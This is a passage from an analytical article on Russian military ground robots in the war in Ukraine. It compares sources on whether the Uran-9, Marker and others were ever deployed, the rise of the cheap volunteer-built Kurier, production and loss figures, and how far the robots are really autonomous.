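Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, nine months after Shoigu's speech. The best-known pre-war robots hardly appeared at the front. Russia was losing many soldiers in assaults, so if it had had dozens of robots that could fight without operators, it would have had good reason to send them. The machines it eventually used in large numbers were smaller and cheaper, and the main one came from volunteers.

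Much of the evidence comes from Ukrainska Pravda, the government-backed UNITED24 Media and StateWatch, a think tank in Kyiv. All three are Ukrainian and have a motive to belittle Russian robots. StateWatch also has some reason to stress how many there are, because it wants to draw attention to manufacturers not yet under sanctions.

### The missing Uran-9

Bendett, who follows Russian state media and pro-war Telegram channels, found in May 2024 that the army had neither deployed nor tested the Uran-9, Shturm, Udar, Soratnik, Nerekhta or Kungas in the fighting. In October 2025, Kohanets wrote in *From Hype to Humiliation*, a UNITED24 Media article based on Defence Blog's reporting, that there was still no verified combat use of the Uran-9. In the most recent check, from April 2026, StateWatch wrote in *Російські наземні роботизовані комплекси (НРК) у війні Росії проти України* ("Russian ground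 robotic systems in Russia's war against Ukraine") that nobody had spotted the Uran-9 on the front line.

Two other UNITED24 Media articles contradict this. Khomenko's *Russia Floods Front Lines in Ukraine With 20+ Types of Ground Robots* lists the Uran-9 and the Marker among the systems now working at the front. It cites StateWatch, but StateWatch's own report rules out the Uran-9 being in use there. Khomenko's *Russia’s New “Shturm” Robot Tank Arrives* mentions in passing that the Uran-9 had trouble in combat in Ukraine, but gives no place or date. Neither article is good evidence that the Uran-9 fought in Ukraine.

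The Ground Forces had expected to accept the Nerekhta into service in 2022. It resurfaced in July 2026, when the ministry showed it alongside a robot called the Karakal. The Izvestia article *Беспилотная серия* ("Unmanned series") (Kretsul, 2026) calls both machines *perspektivnye*, a word Russians often use for equipment still in development.

### The few that did appear

The Uran-6, the unarmed mine-clearing robot from the same factory, did go to Ukraine. Two of them had cleared more than 80,000 square metres of farmland in Chechnya and Ingushetia in 2014, according to *"Железные пехотинцы"* ("Iron infantrymen") (Mingaliev, 2026), an article in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. In Ukraine, Bendett writes, the army used the Uran-6 only after removing any ground or air threat to it. Ukrainska Pravda reports one known deployment, in Mariupol, where the Russians lost one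 of the robots.

The Platforma-M turned up once, in May 2023, somewhere in occupied Ukraine. Bendett thinks this was probably a test and not direct combat.

The Marker received the most publicity. In January 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, a former deputy prime minister who was promoting the robot, announced that it would reach the war zone in February. A volunteer group linked to the military, not the army itself, was to run the trial. The group planned to test the Marker in a combat scenario with anti-tank weapons and as a stationary observation post with a tethered drone. Bendett found no sign of any results, even on the channels that had advertised the robot's arrival. In August 2023 state media were still reporting that the Marker had learned to shoot faster and more accurately than a human. In December 2024, according to StateWatch, Rogozin said the military had lost interest at the demonstration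 stage.

The Shturm, the group of robot tanks for urban combat, later appeared in field trials, but Khomenko notes that at least one vehicle in the footage had a crew on board. Bendett suggests the project had stalled because the army needed every available tank for the war.

### Why the others stayed away

Besides the small numbers, Bendett points out that the invasion came before the army had worked out how the robots should fight alongside tanks and infantry. They were also costly, and the ministry had never said publicly how it would protect them, recover damaged ones or deal with losing them. Nobody had tried to destroy them in most of their tests.

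By 2024, small drones in Ukraine were watching and attacking almost anything that moved within 10 to 15 km of the front. Many were first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target using video from an onboard camera. A vehicle the size of the Uran-9 would have been easy to find. Its command truck would also have been in danger, because even at the 3 km control range the designers intended, it would have been well inside the same strip. Some Russian analysts had warned in 2021 that in a battle between large armoured forces such robots would be "annihilated by artillery fire".

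StateWatch blames low autonomy and poor design. It also reports accusations that the Uran robots' developer and two contractors had embezzled development money. Corruption might help explain the robot's flaws, but the trials in Syria had already revealed them.

The Uran-9's absence does not prove that Russia never built it in series. The series may have been only 20 vehicles, and they may have stayed in the trials that Cranny-Evans reported the army had planned for 2022. Russia could also have used them behind the lines in the guard role that Izvestia had described, where Ukrainian drones would have had fewer chances to film them. Repeated use in assaults would be much harder to hide because both sides record so much of the front.

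The Uran-9's absence from the war is more informative about its autonomy, since a robot that can fight alone does not need a radio link or a nearby operator. This evidence is indirect, because an army might also hold back an autonomous vehicle that is expensive or easy to hit. But commanders apparently did not think it was worth risking even 20 Uran-9s to find out whether they could do anything useful on their own.

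### A robot from volunteers

The Kurier ("Courier"), a small tracked vehicle, is the robot that did reach the front in numbers. Volunteers from Ulan-Ude in Siberia built it with support from Boris Rozhin, a pro-war blogger with more than 870,000 followers, and later handed production to a private company, NRTK KAPS. It can carry supplies or a wounded soldier, and other versions have a machine gun, a grenade launcher, mine-clearing gear or a jammer.

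In May 2024 Rozhin said the basic Kurier cost about 1 million roubles, or $11,000, and expected mass production to make it cheaper. The Platforma-M reportedly cost 6 million. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because the Kurier's price was for a basic platform, and weapons and radios add a good deal. StateWatch puts the price of a fully equipped Impuls, a somewhat larger wartime robot, at 25 million roubles. Still, a military unit can afford to lose a vehicle that costs 1 million roubles, which matters when a robot may survive only a few trips.

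The Kurier's early combat record is mixed. In April 2024 a Russian soldier described several Kuriers driving up to Ukrainian trenches and opening fire with machine guns, which surprised the defenders and caused casualties. Bendett thinks this may be the attack shown in footage from 29 March, in which Ukrainian FPV drones find and destroy the Kuriers. The soldier's account and the footage could both be accurate if the robots fired before the drones arrived.

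That May an officer asked Putin whether industry could mass-produce such robots for assault groups, and Putin said yes.

### How many, and how much use?

StateWatch identified 32 models of Russian ground robot and traced 29 of them to at least 20 manufacturers. It found at least 20 types in combat use. The number of vehicles is much less certain.

| Figure | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 Kuriers in the combat zone | People's Front, a Russian pro-war movement | October 2024 |
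| Several hundred robots of all types delivered in 2024, with about ten times as many planned for 2025 | Defence Minister Belousov | April 2025 |
| Hundreds of robots of all types built per year | StateWatch | April 2026 |
| Thousands of Kuriers distributed | Russian propagandists, according to Ukrainska Pravda | May 2026 |

The People's Front figure comes from *Kurier UGV* (2026), an investigation by the Ukrainian open-source group InformNapalm. The investigation adds that another ten Kuriers arrived in June 2025 and that nobody outside Russia knows the current number. StateWatch's "hundreds" is hard to reconcile with Belousov's plan, which implied thousands in 2025 alone. Either Russia missed the target or StateWatch, which relied largely on Russian media, social networks and company registers, undercounted. It could easily have missed robots that soldiers build themselves. According to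 www1.ru's *A flood of new combat robots will pour into the Russian military*, Belousov said that every Russian army group had set up its own production and that these robots were the most effective.

Recorded losses give a rough idea of how much each side used ground robots. By May 2026 Oryx, a site that counts destroyed equipment from photographs and videos, had recorded 69 Russian ground robots lost and 247 Ukrainian ones. Ukrainska Pravda infers that Ukraine used them far more widely. This is a more likely explanation than Ukrainian robots being three and a half times as fragile. But the count depends on what each side films and publishes, and better Russian drone crews would also raise the Ukrainian figure. A Ukrainian company commander told the newspaper that Russian use "still appears to be experimental".

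Later Russian statements describe ground robots being used on a much larger scale. On 20 November 2026 Lieutenant General Vladimir Konovalov, chief of staff of the army's logistics service, said that ground robots had delivered more than 25,000 tonnes of cargo that year, according to Lenta.ru's *Наземные роботы ВС России доставили свыше 25 тысяч тонн грузов* (2026) ("Russian ground robots have delivered over 25,000 tonnes of cargo"). He said the volume had increased 2.1 times. At 200 kg a load, the capacity of a wheeled robot called the Depesha, this would take 125,000 trips, or nearly 12,000 a month. Ukraine reported more than 25,000 ground robot missions in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, and its government had contracted for over 22,000 robots for 2026.

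If Konovalov's figure is right, Russian use had gone well beyond experiments by late 2026. But his figure does not separate deliveries under fire from safer ones in the rear. Mingaliev writes that robots perform up to 90% of supply tasks on some sectors of the front, while StateWatch puts their share of all logistics at about 0.2%. These two percentages are compatible because trucks carry nearly everything until the last few kilometres.

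### After Starlink

For a time, Russian units avoided the radio problem by using Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. A terminal mounted on the robot gave the operator a stable connection at any distance, over hills and past most jammers. In February 2026 the terminals were blocked for most Russian units, which went back to radio.

Operators then faced the same obstacles as the Uran-9's crews in Syria, as well as Ukrainian jamming. Ukrainska Pravda describes several workarounds. Some units set up chains of repeaters or sent a small drone along with the robot. Others used fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed but can break. In a few cases a soldier sat on the robot and drove it. Internal Russian documents that the newspaper obtained also list overheating, weak batteries and trouble in rain. According to one, a robot covered 3 km a week on average, which suggests that it rarely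 went far into the most dangerous area.

Russian soldiers describe the Kurier more favourably. Sputnik Brasil's *Drone terrestre Kurier russo pode atuar mesmo após ser atingido por drone* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quotes an operator with the call sign Bely, who says the robot resists jamming, keeps moving after a hit from an FPV drone and has never been captured by Ukrainian forces. Bely may be describing his own unit's experience accurately, but the internal documents are more persuasive on the faults because they were not written for the public.

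Losing Starlink would have affected autonomous robots much less. Mingaliev writes that without a signal, current Russian robots can return to a set point or continue along a preset route. Like the Uran-9's preset routes, these functions do not involve choosing a target.

### Assaults without soldiers

Russia has claimed at least one attack by robots alone. *One Robot Detonates, Another Fires Grenades* (Axe, 2025) reports that Russian officials said the 11th airborne assault brigade carried it out in the Zaporizhzhia region. A small robot called the Lyagushka ("Frog") drove up carrying explosives and detonated. A Kurier then fired grenades at the surviving defenders, and a second Kurier laid mines against a counterattack. Bendett told Axe that no footage of the attack was public. There is also no public footage of the first such Ukrainian attack, a year earlier, but Ukraine has released video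 of later ones.

Even if the attack happened as described, operators could have directed every step of it remotely. The same applies to the 28 armed robots that Ukraine sent at Russian lines without infantry in the autumn of 2026. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones stopped them.

StateWatch reported in April 2026 that some Russian ground robots had elements of artificial intelligence, but that the machines in use were still remotely controlled. The main contrary claim, from an unsourced list of specifications in Kohanets's article, is that the Uran-9 has a limited ability to identify and attack enemies without human direction. No public test has shown the Uran-9 doing this.

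Reports from later in 2026 still describe robots controlled by operators. In August, RT en Español's *La innovación que nunca para* (2026) presented a new Russian combat robot whose selling point was that a soldier could control it with a smartphone. On 2 October, the airborne forces parachuted ground robots from an aircraft for the first time, including a Kurier with a machine gun. According to InformNapalm, operators took control after the landing and used the Kurier to support an assault group in the exercise. One operator said the robot took three to five minutes to prepare.
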